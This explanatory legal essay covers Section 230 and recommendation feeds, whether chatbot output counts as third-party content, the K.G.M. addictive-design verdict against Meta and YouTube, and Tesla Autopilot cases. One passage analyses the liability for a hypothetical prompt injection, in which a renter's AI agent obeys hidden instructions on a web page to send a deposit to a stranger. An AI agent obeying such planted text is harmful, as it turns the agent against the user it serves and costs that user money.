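The table compares how the different readings would treat a suit over a harmful post.

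| Reading of Section 230 | Hosting the post | Recommending it in a personalised feed |
|---|---|---|
| Current Ninth Circuit precedent | Protected | Protected |
| Anderson majority | Protected | Not protected if the user did not ask for it |
| Matey | Protected unless the company knew of the danger | Not protected if the company knew of the danger |
| Berzon | Protected | Not protected |
| Nelson | Probably as Matey | Not protected |

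Eric Goldman, a law professor who has long defended Section 230, objected in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* that the case was a strange place for this debate. The trial judge had dismissed the suit as filed too late and had never mentioned Section 230. The panel asked both sides for extra briefs on Section 230 and decided the appeal on that issue, without saying whether the suit was late. Goldman pointed out that the plaintiffs could win a complete reversal on Section 230 and still lose because of the filing date.

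The plaintiffs asked for a rehearing by a larger panel of 11 judges in May 2026, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. Meta opposed the request, arguing that the court did not need to revisit its reading of the statute, Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reported in June. The case is not on the Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026), a list dated November 1, so the court had not granted a rehearing by then. The court declined to rehear Gonzalez in 2022, over a dissent.

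On November 3, 2026, a different Ninth Circuit panel treated the old rule as settled in *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc*. The plaintiff had alleged that Instagram's algorithms steered traffickers towards vulnerable users. The judges held that Section 230 barred this part of her suit and that *Moody* had not overruled *Dyroff*, citing Berzon's own concurrence in support.

### Is recommending a kind of publishing?

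The main arguments on both sides appeared in Force v. Facebook, which the Second Circuit decided in 2019. Victims of Hamas attacks in Israel, and their families, said that Facebook's algorithms had shown the group's posts to people likely to support it and had introduced those people to one another. Two of the three judges held that Section 230 barred the claims. They reasoned that publishers have always decided what to show to which readers, and that using software to do this well does not stop a company from being a publisher.

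Chief Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed. He wrote that when Facebook suggests a friend or a group, it sends its own message, not a third party's, that the user would like that person or group. He also thought that building a network of people is different from publishing what they say. Berzon and Nelson both relied on his opinion in 2026.

The Fourth Circuit sided with the Force majority in M.P. v. Meta in 2025. The plaintiff was the daughter of the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, one of nine people murdered by the white supremacist Dylann Roof at a historically Black church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. She claimed that Facebook had radicalised Roof by recommending racist material to him. The judges ruled 2–1 for Meta on Section 230, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Claims Against Meta Over South Carolina Mass Shooting*, and found that her complaint would have failed even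 without the statute.

The trial judge in that case had written that weighing a robust internet against the harm done by its worst users is "quintessentially the function of Congress, not the courts" (quoted in Reason (2025)). That is a good argument against courts inventing an exception to the statute, but it doesn't help much with what "publisher" meant in 1996, which judges have to settle. In October 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear the daughter's appeal, which ended her suit (ABA Journal).

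Goldman argues that Section 230 should protect recommendations because promotion is part of publishing. A book publisher that accepts a manuscript also distributes the copies, and every decision to publish one thing gives it priority over everything left out. If Section 230 covers the decision to publish an item but not the decision to promote it, he argues, the statute becomes something like an immunity for file storage. The reply is that a service would keep more protection than that even under Berzon's reading. It could still host and remove posts without being liable for their content, and Shwartz left room for search results. But a large service has to put posts in some order, and Berzon's reasoning does not make clear which orders, if any, would be safe.

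Goldman also says that the Anderson court misread Moody, a First Amendment case that did not discuss Section 230. He seems right. The question in Moody was whether platforms were expressing something when they arranged other people's posts. The question under Section 230 is whether the plaintiff's claim is about information that other people provided. The answer to both can be yes. An editor who puts a columnist's article on the front page makes an expressive choice, but the columnist still provided the article. Nelson conceded that the two questions are distinct and that neither his court nor the Supreme Court had reconciled them. Katzmann's and Matey's arguments avoid this problem because they rest on the words of the 1996 statute, so they are the sounder basis for the plaintiffs' side.

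The justices in Moody also did not decide whether a feed expresses anything if it responds only to what users do, as feeds largely do. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the same doubt in her concurrence. According to the privacy group EPIC, a Ninth Circuit panel noted in a case about a California law on addictive feeds that ranking by behavioural profiling is probably not expressive. If so, Anderson's reasoning would not apply to a feed that only maximises engagement, since such a feed would not be the company's speech. TikTok's feed also used demographics, which may be why the Third Circuit thought the problem did not arise, though choosing videos by a child's age does not seem to express a message either.

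Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented from the Court's refusal to hear Doe v. Snap in 2024. He accused platforms of claiming the feed as their own speech when they want constitutional protection, then denying that it is their speech when someone sues. Blake Reid, in *SCOTUS Passes on 230 Review in Doe v. Snap*, called Thomas's reasoning confused. The front-page example suggests why the platforms' two positions are compatible, though judges' annoyance with them is understandable.

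In Patterson v. Meta, a New York appeals court concluded that the law protects platforms' recommendations under either position. A gunman had murdered ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022, and victims' families claimed that several platforms had addicted him to their feeds and shown him racist material. In July 2025 the court dismissed the claims against the platforms by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that Section 230 protects recommendations if they are a way of publishing other people's content, and that the First Amendment protects them if they are the platforms' own speech, as the Third Circuit had held.

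This is probably the best argument against expecting much from Anderson, because it suggests that a plaintiff who gets past Section 230 will face a different defence. But the First Amendment does not protect all expression from lawsuits. Companies pay damages for their own defamatory statements and misleading advertisements, and courts have to consider what was said, to whom and with what knowledge. A recommendation that is not expressive would get no First Amendment protection. The two dissenting votes in Patterson gave the families a right to appeal to the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. That court's reading of Section 230 binds only New York's state courts, because the U.S. Supreme Court has the final say on federal statutes.

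As of August, the Supreme Court had refused every recent petition about Section 230, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). Meta has asked the Court to decide the narrower question of whether a company may appeal a Section 230 loss before trial. For now, the same claim about the same feed can go to discovery in Philadelphia but be dismissed on the first motion in San Francisco, Charleston or Manhattan.

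### Who provides an AI's output?

Every court in this dispute assumes that a person made the video or wrote the post, and the judges disagree about what the company added. A chatbot's reply has no such author, which was the problem behind Justice Gorsuch's remark about AI poetry in the Gonzalez argument. A company that is responsible even "in part" for creating information counts as its provider, so the developer seems to be unprotected under any of the readings in the table. Even in Doe 1, the most favourable of the recent rulings for a platform, the Ninth Circuit relied on Facebook having supplied something like blank text boxes, whereas a language model writes the text.

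Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, made this argument in 2023 about false accusations in chatbot replies. That year, Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley also doubted that Section 230 would cover much generated text, though they thought a system that mostly quotes its sources would have a stronger claim to protection.

The lawyer Jess Miers argued the opposite. She described a model as a more elaborate form of autocomplete, which produces nothing until a user types a prompt and draws its words from text that other people wrote. If a search engine's suggestions are protected, she argued, a chatbot's replies should be too.

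The material-contribution test handles false statements by chatbots fairly well. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a local dentist has ever lost her licence, and it replies, falsely, that she lost it for fraud. The user supplied only the dentist's name and an innocent question. If no page in the training data accuses her of anything, then no third party supplied the accusation, and it must have come from the model. Section 230 also defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, so two parties can both be providers of the same information. A user who deliberately coaxes a libel out of a chatbot may therefore be responsible for it without relieving the developer of responsibility.

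Other answers about the same dentist would be harder to classify:

- The chatbot quotes a false newspaper article word for word. The newspaper provided the information, and the developer has a good defence.
- It summarises the false article accurately in new words. The developer's model wrote the sentence, but what makes the sentence unlawful came from the newspaper. The developer would probably win in the Ninth Circuit, where the contribution has to be to the illegality.
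- It summarises a true article that says a board cleared the dentist of fraud, and leaves out the clearing. The developer should lose. In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), the source of the material-contribution test, the Ninth Circuit gave almost this example, an editor who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork.
- It polishes a false review that the user wrote. The accusation is the user's, unless the polishing makes it worse.

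A single product can do all four in one conversation, so Section 230 would sometimes protect one sentence of a reply and not the next. Section 230 would therefore be much less useful to a developer than to a social network, whose lawyers can usually end a case without anyone examining how a particular post was produced.

The most prominent American chatbot rulings of 2025 were not based on Section 230. In May, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law in a suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The same month, a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead. The company had not relied on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss. This is slight evidence that the defence was weak, since defendants with a strong Section 230 defence usually raise it first.

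Section 230 may protect deployers and users more than developers, since the developer's model produced the words. Suppose a property company runs its tenant helpline on a developer's model, and the model falsely tells an applicant that a previous tenant was a drug dealer. The property company could argue that the developer provided the information. The California Supreme Court accepted a related argument in Barrett v. Rosenthal (2006), holding that Section 230 protects an individual user who reposts someone else's defamatory article. The previous tenant would answer that the property company was partly responsible for the reply because it chose the model, wrote its instructions and gave it the tenancy records. The tenant's argument seems stronger against a deployer that shaped the system than against a user who merely forwards a chatbot's answer. If courts accept the defence, claims will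 shift towards the developer, the only company that cannot argue that the words came from someone else.

A social network would likewise keep its protection for posts that its users' agents write, because those words come from someone else, but not for posts by an agent the network itself supplied.

When an agent acts, a court also has to ask whether the plaintiff is treating the company as a publisher. The flooded shop is an easy case, but the question is harder when an agent does something harmful because of what it read. Suppose a renter's agent, looking for apartments, opens a web page with hidden instructions to send the deposit to a stranger's account, and follows them. The developer could argue that the harmful information came from the page's author, and that it could have prevented the loss only by screening other people's pages. The argument is not frivolous, because the Ninth Circuit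 often treats a duty to monitor third-party content as a publisher's duty.

A Section 230 defense would probably fail. The developer did not publish the page to anyone, and the renter is complaining about a payment. The developer also could have prevented the loss without reading any web pages, for instance by having the agent ask the renter before sending money to a new account. The November ruling on Instagram's reporting tool relied on the same distinction. A renter's lawyer who wants to avoid Section 230 should therefore base the claim on the missing confirmation step, not on the page's contents.

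## K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube: liability for how a feed is designed

While appeals judges disagreed over whether recommending a post counts as publishing it, lawyers for young social media users brought cases that they hoped would not depend on the answer. They sued over features that work in much the same way whatever people post, such as endless feeds. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded a young woman $6 million on that theory.

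The theory goes back to Lemmon v. Snap, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2021. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened Snapchat's speed filter, which showed the user's speed on a photo or video. Parents of two of the men sued Snap for negligent design, alleging that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for reaching 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew this but kept the filter.

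The trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. The parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product, and Snap could have made that product safer without editing or removing any user's post. Snap had also made the filter itself, so the claim didn't rest on information from anyone else. The judges added that the parents could not have blamed Snap for carrying videos that their sons' friends posted of themselves speeding.

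Instagram is a harder case than a speed filter, because it has very little to offer without other people's posts.

### The Los Angeles trial

Kaley G.M., identified in court papers as K.G.M., was a minor when she sued the companies behind Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat in 2023. Her case is one of thousands grouped before Judge Carolyn Kuhl in California state court. It went to trial first as a bellwether, a test case whose result does not bind the other cases but helps both sides estimate what they are worth. TikTok and Snap settled with her days before the trial, leaving Meta and Google as defendants.

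Her lawyers blamed infinite scrolling, videos that play automatically, notifications, and recommendations chosen to hold her attention. The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* also lists beauty filters. Kuhl let the case go to a jury in November 2025, according to R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*. She reasoned that even if infinite scroll only led a user to harmful content, there could still be "liability for harm arising from the design feature itself" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google*). At trial she told the jurors to disregard what the posts and videos contained.

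Kaley, then 20, testified that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and was on social media "all day long" as a child. She said the resulting addiction worsened her mental health. Her diagnoses included anxiety and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

Meta and Google replied that Kaley's troubles began at home, before she had opened either app. *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (Daily Journal, 2026) reported that they cited alleged abuse by her mother, her father's departure when she was three, and treatment records in which social media came up only occasionally. No clinician had diagnosed her with an addiction. But *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) explains that she only had to meet the "substantial factor" test, so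 a juror could believe much of the defence's account of her childhood and still find for her.

YouTube also argued that it was more like television than a social network, and that Kaley had watched Shorts, its short vertical videos, for an average of about a minute a day. That figure helps YouTube less than it seems to because it covers only Shorts, which began in 2020, when she was about 14. It leaves out eight years of ordinary videos and the autoplay feature that played them one after another.

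Her lawyers relied on internal documents about engagement to show what the companies knew. One set out YouTube's "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of raising viewing above a billion hours a day by the end of 2016. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified for a day. He insisted that Meta does not design its apps to maximise the time people spend on them, and disputed documents that suggested it did. Two jurors later told reporters that his testimony "didn't sit well with us" because he seemed to change parts of it.

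A target for viewing hours proves that YouTube wanted people to watch more, but not that it knew this would hurt children. The jurors nonetheless found that both companies knew their platforms were dangerous, or likely to be, for minors, and failed to warn adequately. They also found malice, oppression or fraud, which California requires for punitive damages. A plaintiff has to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for the rest of the case.

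The jury reached its verdict on March 25, the ninth day of deliberations. In a California civil case, nine of the 12 jurors have to agree. This jury voted 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on the amount of damages and how to divide them.

| | Share of fault | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total | Shareholders' equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 70% | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million | $217 billion |
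| Google | 30% | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $1.8 million | $415 billion (parent company) |

The jurors deliberated on punitive damages for about 40 minutes, with the equity figures in front of them. Meta's share came to roughly 0.001% of its equity, about what a $1 fine would be to someone worth $100,000. The verdict matters to Meta because of how many other people are suing. *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (Sunil, 2026) reports more than 3,300 similar suits in California's courts and about 2,400 in federal court. If every California plaintiff won $6 million, the defendants would owe about $20 billion. That isn't a forecast, since some of those plaintiffs have weaker evidence than Kaley and others have worse injuries.

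The verdict was for negligence, so the jury never had to decide whether an app is a product. Judge Nelson had foreseen that this question would be difficult for the Rohingya plaintiffs, who sued Meta partly under strict product liability. AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling* says K.G.M.'s lawyers treated the two apps as "defectively designed goods". That fairly describes their strategy, but a plaintiff who can prove negligence does not need to show that the apps are goods.

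### The motion to overturn the verdict

In May, Meta asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside, arguing that the trial evidence had repeatedly tied Kaley's troubles to what she viewed and not to features such as autoplay (Claims Journal's *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026)). Google also sought to overturn the verdict or get a new trial.

Kuhl denied both companies' requests on June 9. She held that Section 230 does not address their design choices, and she found "substantial evidence" that Instagram's features had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026)). According to *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), by Kaley's law firm, Social Media Victims Law Center, Kuhl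 also found that Meta had "never provided adequate warnings" about the features and that the evidence supported the punitive damages.

Meta appealed, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported on July 15 that YouTube had done the same. Such appeals in California often take more than a year, so a decision before 2027 is unlikely. The companies' best chance is probably to contest the meaning of Section 230, on which the appeals judges need not defer to the jury. The judges may consider the Ninth Circuit's view that matching users with content is publishing, but they don't have to follow it, because Ninth Circuit rulings don't bind state courts.

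### New Mexico and the attorneys general

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. The state's attorney general had sued under a consumer protection statute. According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026), the jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million, which works out to 75,000 violations. On August 7, a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a youth mental health fund.

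A much larger case was due to open in federal court in Oakland on August 18. Nearly 30 states accused Meta of misrepresenting how addictive its platforms were and of illegally collecting data about children under 13. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were to present their claims first. The sum at stake was $1.4 trillion, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026).

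The trial opened on schedule but never reached a verdict. On August 26, in the trial's second week, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 51 states and territories. It must pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus about $5 billion more if other major social media companies accept similar protections for minors (Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026)). It also agreed to restrict how minors use its apps, including through default daily time limits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal with the 29 states in her case the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not join the settlement.

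The settlement is strong evidence of what Meta would pay to end the trial, but it doesn't help establish what Section 230 means. Even the minimum payment is more than 2,000 times the Los Angeles verdict, but under 1% of the sum at stake. It settles the states' claims but not private suits like Kaley's.

### Why Meta could not appeal before trial

On August 10, sixteen days before it settled, Meta lost the appeal that might have spared it the trial. The Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not a right to avoid trial. A company can usually appeal early only over a right that the trial itself would destroy. A soldier's or police officer's immunity from suit is such a right, because it would be worth little after a six-week trial.

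Meta's best textual argument came from another part of Section 230, which provides that "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under conflicting state laws. Meta argued that if the statute only prevented liability, the bar on causes of action would be redundant. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen answered that Congress was probably being doubly careful. Congress added the phrase late in the drafting, among changes it described as "minor modifications", and immunity from suit would not have been minor. When Congress wants to create such an immunity, she wrote, "it knows how to say so unequivocally" (quoted in Daily Journal's *9th Circuit rejects Meta, TikTok bid for immediate appeal of Section 230* (2026)). The panel did not decide whether Section 230 covers claims about addictive design.

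To illustrate how the ruling affects settlements with invented numbers, suppose a trial costs a company $5 million in legal fees and has a 50% chance of ending in a $6 million verdict. Suppose also that an appeal costs $0.5 million and has a 40% chance of ending the case under Section 230.

- If the company can appeal first, it spends $0.5 million and then faces a 60% chance of a trial that will cost it $8 million on average. Its expected cost is $5.3 million.
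- If it has to go through the trial first, it spends $5 million for certain. Half the time it loses, pays for the appeal and still has a 60% chance of owing the verdict. Its expected cost is about $7 million.

The company should therefore be willing to pay about $1.7 million more to settle, though the plaintiff's case is no stronger. The difference grows if one early appeal could end a whole group of suits, because without that appeal the company has to keep paying for discovery and trials until the appeal from the first verdict is over. Its executives also have to testify and its internal documents become public, even if Section 230 eventually protects it.

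Still, the ruling can't be the only reason Meta settled with the states. It had already lost to two juries. In May, it had also joined Google, TikTok and Snap in settling the first federal case brought by a school district, as the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) noted. The next trials of school districts' claims are due in early 2027.

An early appeal also helps a company less if it loses, as Meta did on Section 230 in Nevada and Massachusetts. Nevada's highest court heard Meta's objections before trial, reasoning that a later appeal might not be an adequate remedy if an immunity applied. The highest court in Massachusetts also allowed an early appeal, according to Mealey's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026).

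### Can design be separated from content?

Meta's basic objection is that a feed is a way of presenting other people's posts, so a complaint about the feed is a complaint about publishing. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to the Supreme Court in the Nevada case, Meta compared its choices with a newspaper's decisions about how many articles to print and which to put on the front page. Meta also argued that the harm depends on the content. Nevada alleged that Instagram's features exposed young users to more "triggering content", and an endless feed of dull posts would harm few people.

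In its *Order Denying Petitions*, issued on April 24, 2026, the Nevada Supreme Court answered that the state's claims "explicitly target the design" of the platforms. The state accused Meta of breaching a duty to make a reasonably safe product, the duty in Lemmon, and said it was not trying to base liability on content. Two weeks earlier, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court had reached a similar conclusion about Instagram. Both courts were ruling on motions to dismiss, so neither found that the features had harmed anyone.

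The disclaimer can't settle much by itself, since any plaintiff's lawyer can write one, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against the Rohingya plaintiffs even though they framed their claim as one about design. The court usually asks what the company would have to do to avoid liability, which is a more useful test. Meta could stop sending notifications at 2 a.m. or make the feed finite without knowing what any post says. But to stop recommending the posts that keep a teenager scrolling, it would have to change which posts she sees, which is much harder to distinguish from a publishing decision.

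Judges who sort claims feature by feature still draw the line between publishing decisions and design choices in different places. In a 2023 order in the private federal suits in Oakland, Gonzalez Rogers let through claims about weak parental controls and age checks, but held that Section 230 barred claims about recommendation algorithms and infinite scroll. She later limited the attorneys general's unfair-practices claims as well. In Los Angeles, Kuhl treated infinite scroll as a design choice and let a jury hold Meta liable partly for it.

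Meta's factual point is strongest on Kaley's body dysmorphia. It is hard to see how infinite scroll could contribute to that condition independently of the pictures she saw, and telling jurors to disregard the pictures doesn't remove them as a cause. A beauty filter is different because it is similar to Snap's speed filter. The best evidence against Meta's point was Kaley's testimony that online bullying made her feel bad but staying away made her feel worse. That suggests a compulsion separate from whether she liked what she saw, although it doesn't show which feature produced it.

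Meta also accuses the Nevada court of contradicting itself. The court ruled that Section 230 does not protect Meta's choices because they are Meta's own, and that the First Amendment does not protect them because they do not express anything. "Each conclusion is wrong, but both cannot be right," Meta's lawyers wrote. But both can be right, because a company can be responsible for a choice that expresses nothing, such as a newspaper's choice of an ink that gives readers a rash.

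The objection to that comparison is that the ink harms people whatever they think of the articles, while endless scroll works by making it easier to keep reading. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers for the same reason, and people don't generally think they should owe damages for readers' lost sleep. The state courts have not given a clear rule for when holding someone's attention becomes a defect. The most obvious factors are the users' age and the companies' knowledge of the danger, both of which mattered in Los Angeles. Even so, the First Amendment argument seems a more serious threat to these verdicts than Section 230, at least for features such as autoplay and late-night notifications.

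Eric Goldman, quoted in Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, also worried that redesigning social media may help some victims but will hurt communities that benefit from it now and that "didn't have any voice in the trial". In Learned Hand's terms, the burden of a precaution includes what other users lose by it, and a jury hearing about one injured woman will have trouble measuring that. Juries have the same problem in cases about cars and medicines, though, and the defendant has a strong incentive to present evidence of those losses. Google's lawyer told the jurors that YouTube had offered parental controls and "quiet hours" for years.

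The Supreme Court may not resolve the dispute soon. In August, Meta asked it to review the Nevada and Massachusetts rulings, claiming in the Nevada petition that courts were split 8–4 in its favour on Section 230. Both states then joined the settlement, which resolves the participating states' cases, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). The justices therefore probably have nothing left to decide in either petition. The question is more likely to reach them through a suit that Meta has not settled, and K.G.M. is the furthest along of those.

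## Autopilot crashes blamed on the driver

Meta and Google told the Los Angeles jury that K.G.M.'s troubles began at home. Tesla has a simpler defence when one of its cars crashes under software control, because it tells every driver to keep watching the road. Its Autopilot system, introduced in 2015, steers, brakes and accelerates within a lane. Full Self-Driving also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals. Despite their names, both are Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise at all times. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that it believed involved driver assistance. Those crashes caused about two dozen deaths, according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), which also reports the number of investigations.

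### Two California trials

Justine Hsu was using Autopilot in stop-and-go traffic in Arcadia, near Los Angeles, when her Model S swerved into a concrete median at 20 to 30 miles per hour. The airbag broke her jaw, knocked out several teeth and damaged nerves in her face. She sued in 2020 for more than $3 million, alleging that Autopilot and the airbag were defectively designed. Tesla answered that its manual warned against using Autopilot on city streets.

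After a three-week trial, the jury awarded Hsu nothing on April 21, 2023. It also found that Tesla had not intentionally failed to disclose facts, according to KSL's *Tesla wins bellwether trial over Autopilot car crash*. Jurors told Roy, Levine and Jin that distraction was to blame and that Tesla had clearly warned that the car did not drive itself (*Tesla's Autopilot never claimed to be self-pilot*, 2023).

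The warnings seem to have answered the complaint that Tesla had hidden Autopilot's limits, and to have lowered what a driver could reasonably expect of it. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla Wins First Trial Involving “Autopilot,” but More Serious Cases Loom* (2023) explains that the jury concluded Autopilot had performed as safely as a reasonable consumer would expect. A driver who has read that Autosteer, the steering feature, is only for highways can expect less of it on a street in Arcadia, though few people expect a car to swerve into a median. A warning would matter less under the risk-benefit test, where the jury would also have to ask whether Tesla could cheaply have stopped drivers from using Autosteer on such streets.

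The second trial concerned a 2019 crash that killed Micah Lee and seriously injured his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy. Lee's Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 miles per hour, hit a palm tree and burst into flames. The plaintiffs asked for $400 million plus punitive damages. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on.

On October 31, 2023, the jury found for Tesla by nine votes to three. Daily Journal's *Tesla wins defense verdict in nation’s 1st Autopilot wrongful death trial* (2023) described the suit as a design-defect case, but according to Reuters' *Tesla wins first US Autopilot trial involving fatal crash* (2023), the jurors had to decide only whether a manufacturing defect had affected the steering. The plaintiffs' lawyer had shown them a 2017 internal Tesla analysis that listed an "incorrect steering command"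 as a defect. Tesla said the document covered theoretical problems. Tesla later added a system that prevents Autopilot from making the turn at issue.

The Lee verdict is weak evidence about Autopilot's design because the jury was asked about a manufacturing defect, and software that steers badly in every copy has a design defect. Matthew Wansley, a law professor and former general counsel of a self-driving startup, told Reuters that he would have found the question confusing as a juror. The passengers, who had not been driving, got nothing because the jury found no defect. If it had found one, Lee's drinking could have reduced what Tesla owed them.

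Bryant Walker Smith, another law professor, told Reuters that both verdicts showed that juries still treat the human in the driver's seat as "where the buck stops". His explanation fits the Hsu jurors' account better than it fits the Lee verdict, where the jury may have doubted that Autopilot was steering.

### Huang and Banner

The next case due for trial involved a driver on the kind of road that the warnings approved. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was commuting on a divided highway in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 when Autopilot steered his Model X out of its lane and into a concrete barrier at more than 70 miles per hour. His family sued in 2019 for negligence and wrongful death. They said Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, leading owners to believe they didn't have to stay vigilant, according to Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family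 of Apple engineer* (2024).

Huang had been playing a game on his phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes and recommends safety measures, found that he could have seen the car drifting towards the barrier for several seconds. He had also told family and friends that the car tended to veer at that spot. His texts about this would have supported a design claim by suggesting that the fault was repeatable, but they would also have helped the defence by showing that he knew of the danger and picked up his phone anyway.

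The NTSB also named Autopilot among the probable causes, as Axios' *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot crash lawsuit* (2024) noted, but federal law bars the use of the Board's reports as evidence in suits for damages. Tesla settled for an undisclosed sum on April 8, 2024, the day before the trial was due to start. Its lawyers said it settled to "end years of litigation", according to LegalReader's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Fatal Autopilot-related Crash in California* (2024). This appears to have been Tesla's first settlement over Autopilot, and it left open whether a jury would have blamed Huang. Tesla later settled a suit by Caleb Mendoza, who was seriously injured in a crash that killed his brother. That suit also accused Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, of misrepresenting Autopilot, Electrek reported.

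Jeremy Banner's case produced the most useful written ruling. Early one morning in 2019, Banner turned on Autopilot in his Model 3 in Palm Beach County, Florida, with the speed set to 69 miles per hour, 14 above the limit. About ten seconds later, the car drove under a semi-trailer whose driver had allegedly run a stop sign, and Banner died instantly. The car did not brake, and it detected no input from Banner on the wheel or pedals for the last eight seconds, or about 800 feet, before the crash.

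His estate sued for strict liability and negligence, then asked to add a claim for punitive damages. The trial judge agreed for three reasons:

- Tesla knew about the risk from crossing traffic but had not changed the system or warned of it adequately, and had misrepresented the technology in its advertising.
- It had not restricted the system to highways without crossing traffic.
- It monitored drivers by the force of their hands on the wheel instead of with a camera.

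Three appeals judges reversed that decision on February 26, 2025. Judge Kuntz (2025) wrote in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* that Florida allows punitive damages for negligence only if it is bad enough to support a manslaughter conviction, a higher standard than gross negligence. He relied on a 1986 case in which the Florida Supreme Court refused to reinstate $3 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after a car's fuel tank exploded in a rear-end collision. Banner's estate had not shown that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its features were likely to cause death or serious injury. Kuntz wrote that the features met all industry and regulatory standards and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Banner had accepted a notice that Autosteer was meant for highways with no cross-traffic, and the car displayed an instruction to keep hands on the wheel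 each time a driver engaged Autosteer.

The weak part of the opinion is its statement that Tesla could not be liable for failing to provide technology "that did not exist". General Motors had been selling a system that worked only on mapped highways and watched the driver with a camera since 2017, so the statement is a poor answer to the second and third reasons. It may be fair about brakes that reliably detect a crossing trailer at highway speed. The ruling did not depend on the statement, though, because a maker can omit an available safeguard without coming close to manslaughter.

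The ruling concerned only punitive damages, so the estate could still seek compensation at trial. Sri reports in *Tesla Settles 2019 Model 3 Autopilot Crash Lawsuit Days Before Separate Trial* that the parties instead reached a confidential settlement in July 2025. Florida's test helps only companies whose worst conduct was a failure to add precautions. Banner would offer little protection to a developer that hid test results showing that its agent was likely to kill someone.

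### Two drivers in criminal court

In these civil cases, the driver whom Tesla blamed was usually the injured person. When a bystander dies, prosecutors may charge the driver.

On December 29, 2019, limousine driver Kevin Aziz Riad was in a Model S on Autopilot when it left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit another car, killing two people. Los Angeles prosecutors charged him in October 2021 with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving partial automation, according to Krisher and Dazio (2022). He faced more than seven years in prison, pleaded no contest and got probation in June 2023. CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail* lists the terms as two years' probation with 90 days of house arrest,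 31 days of work service and 100 hours of community service. A court later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution.

Prosecutors did not charge Tesla, but regulators were investigating it, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars to update the software that is supposed to check whether drivers are paying attention, Fortune (2023) reported. The recall means that the regulator was concerned about the car as well as its drivers, though it doesn't prove that better monitoring would have stopped Riad.

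Uber paid Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel of a self-driving Volvo it was testing in Tempe, Arizona, and to intervene if the software failed. On the night of March 18, 2018, the car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds earlier but did not identify that she was moving into the car's path, according to Fox News. It did not alert Vasquez either. Police believed that she was watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing but she was looking at Uber's messaging app for employees.

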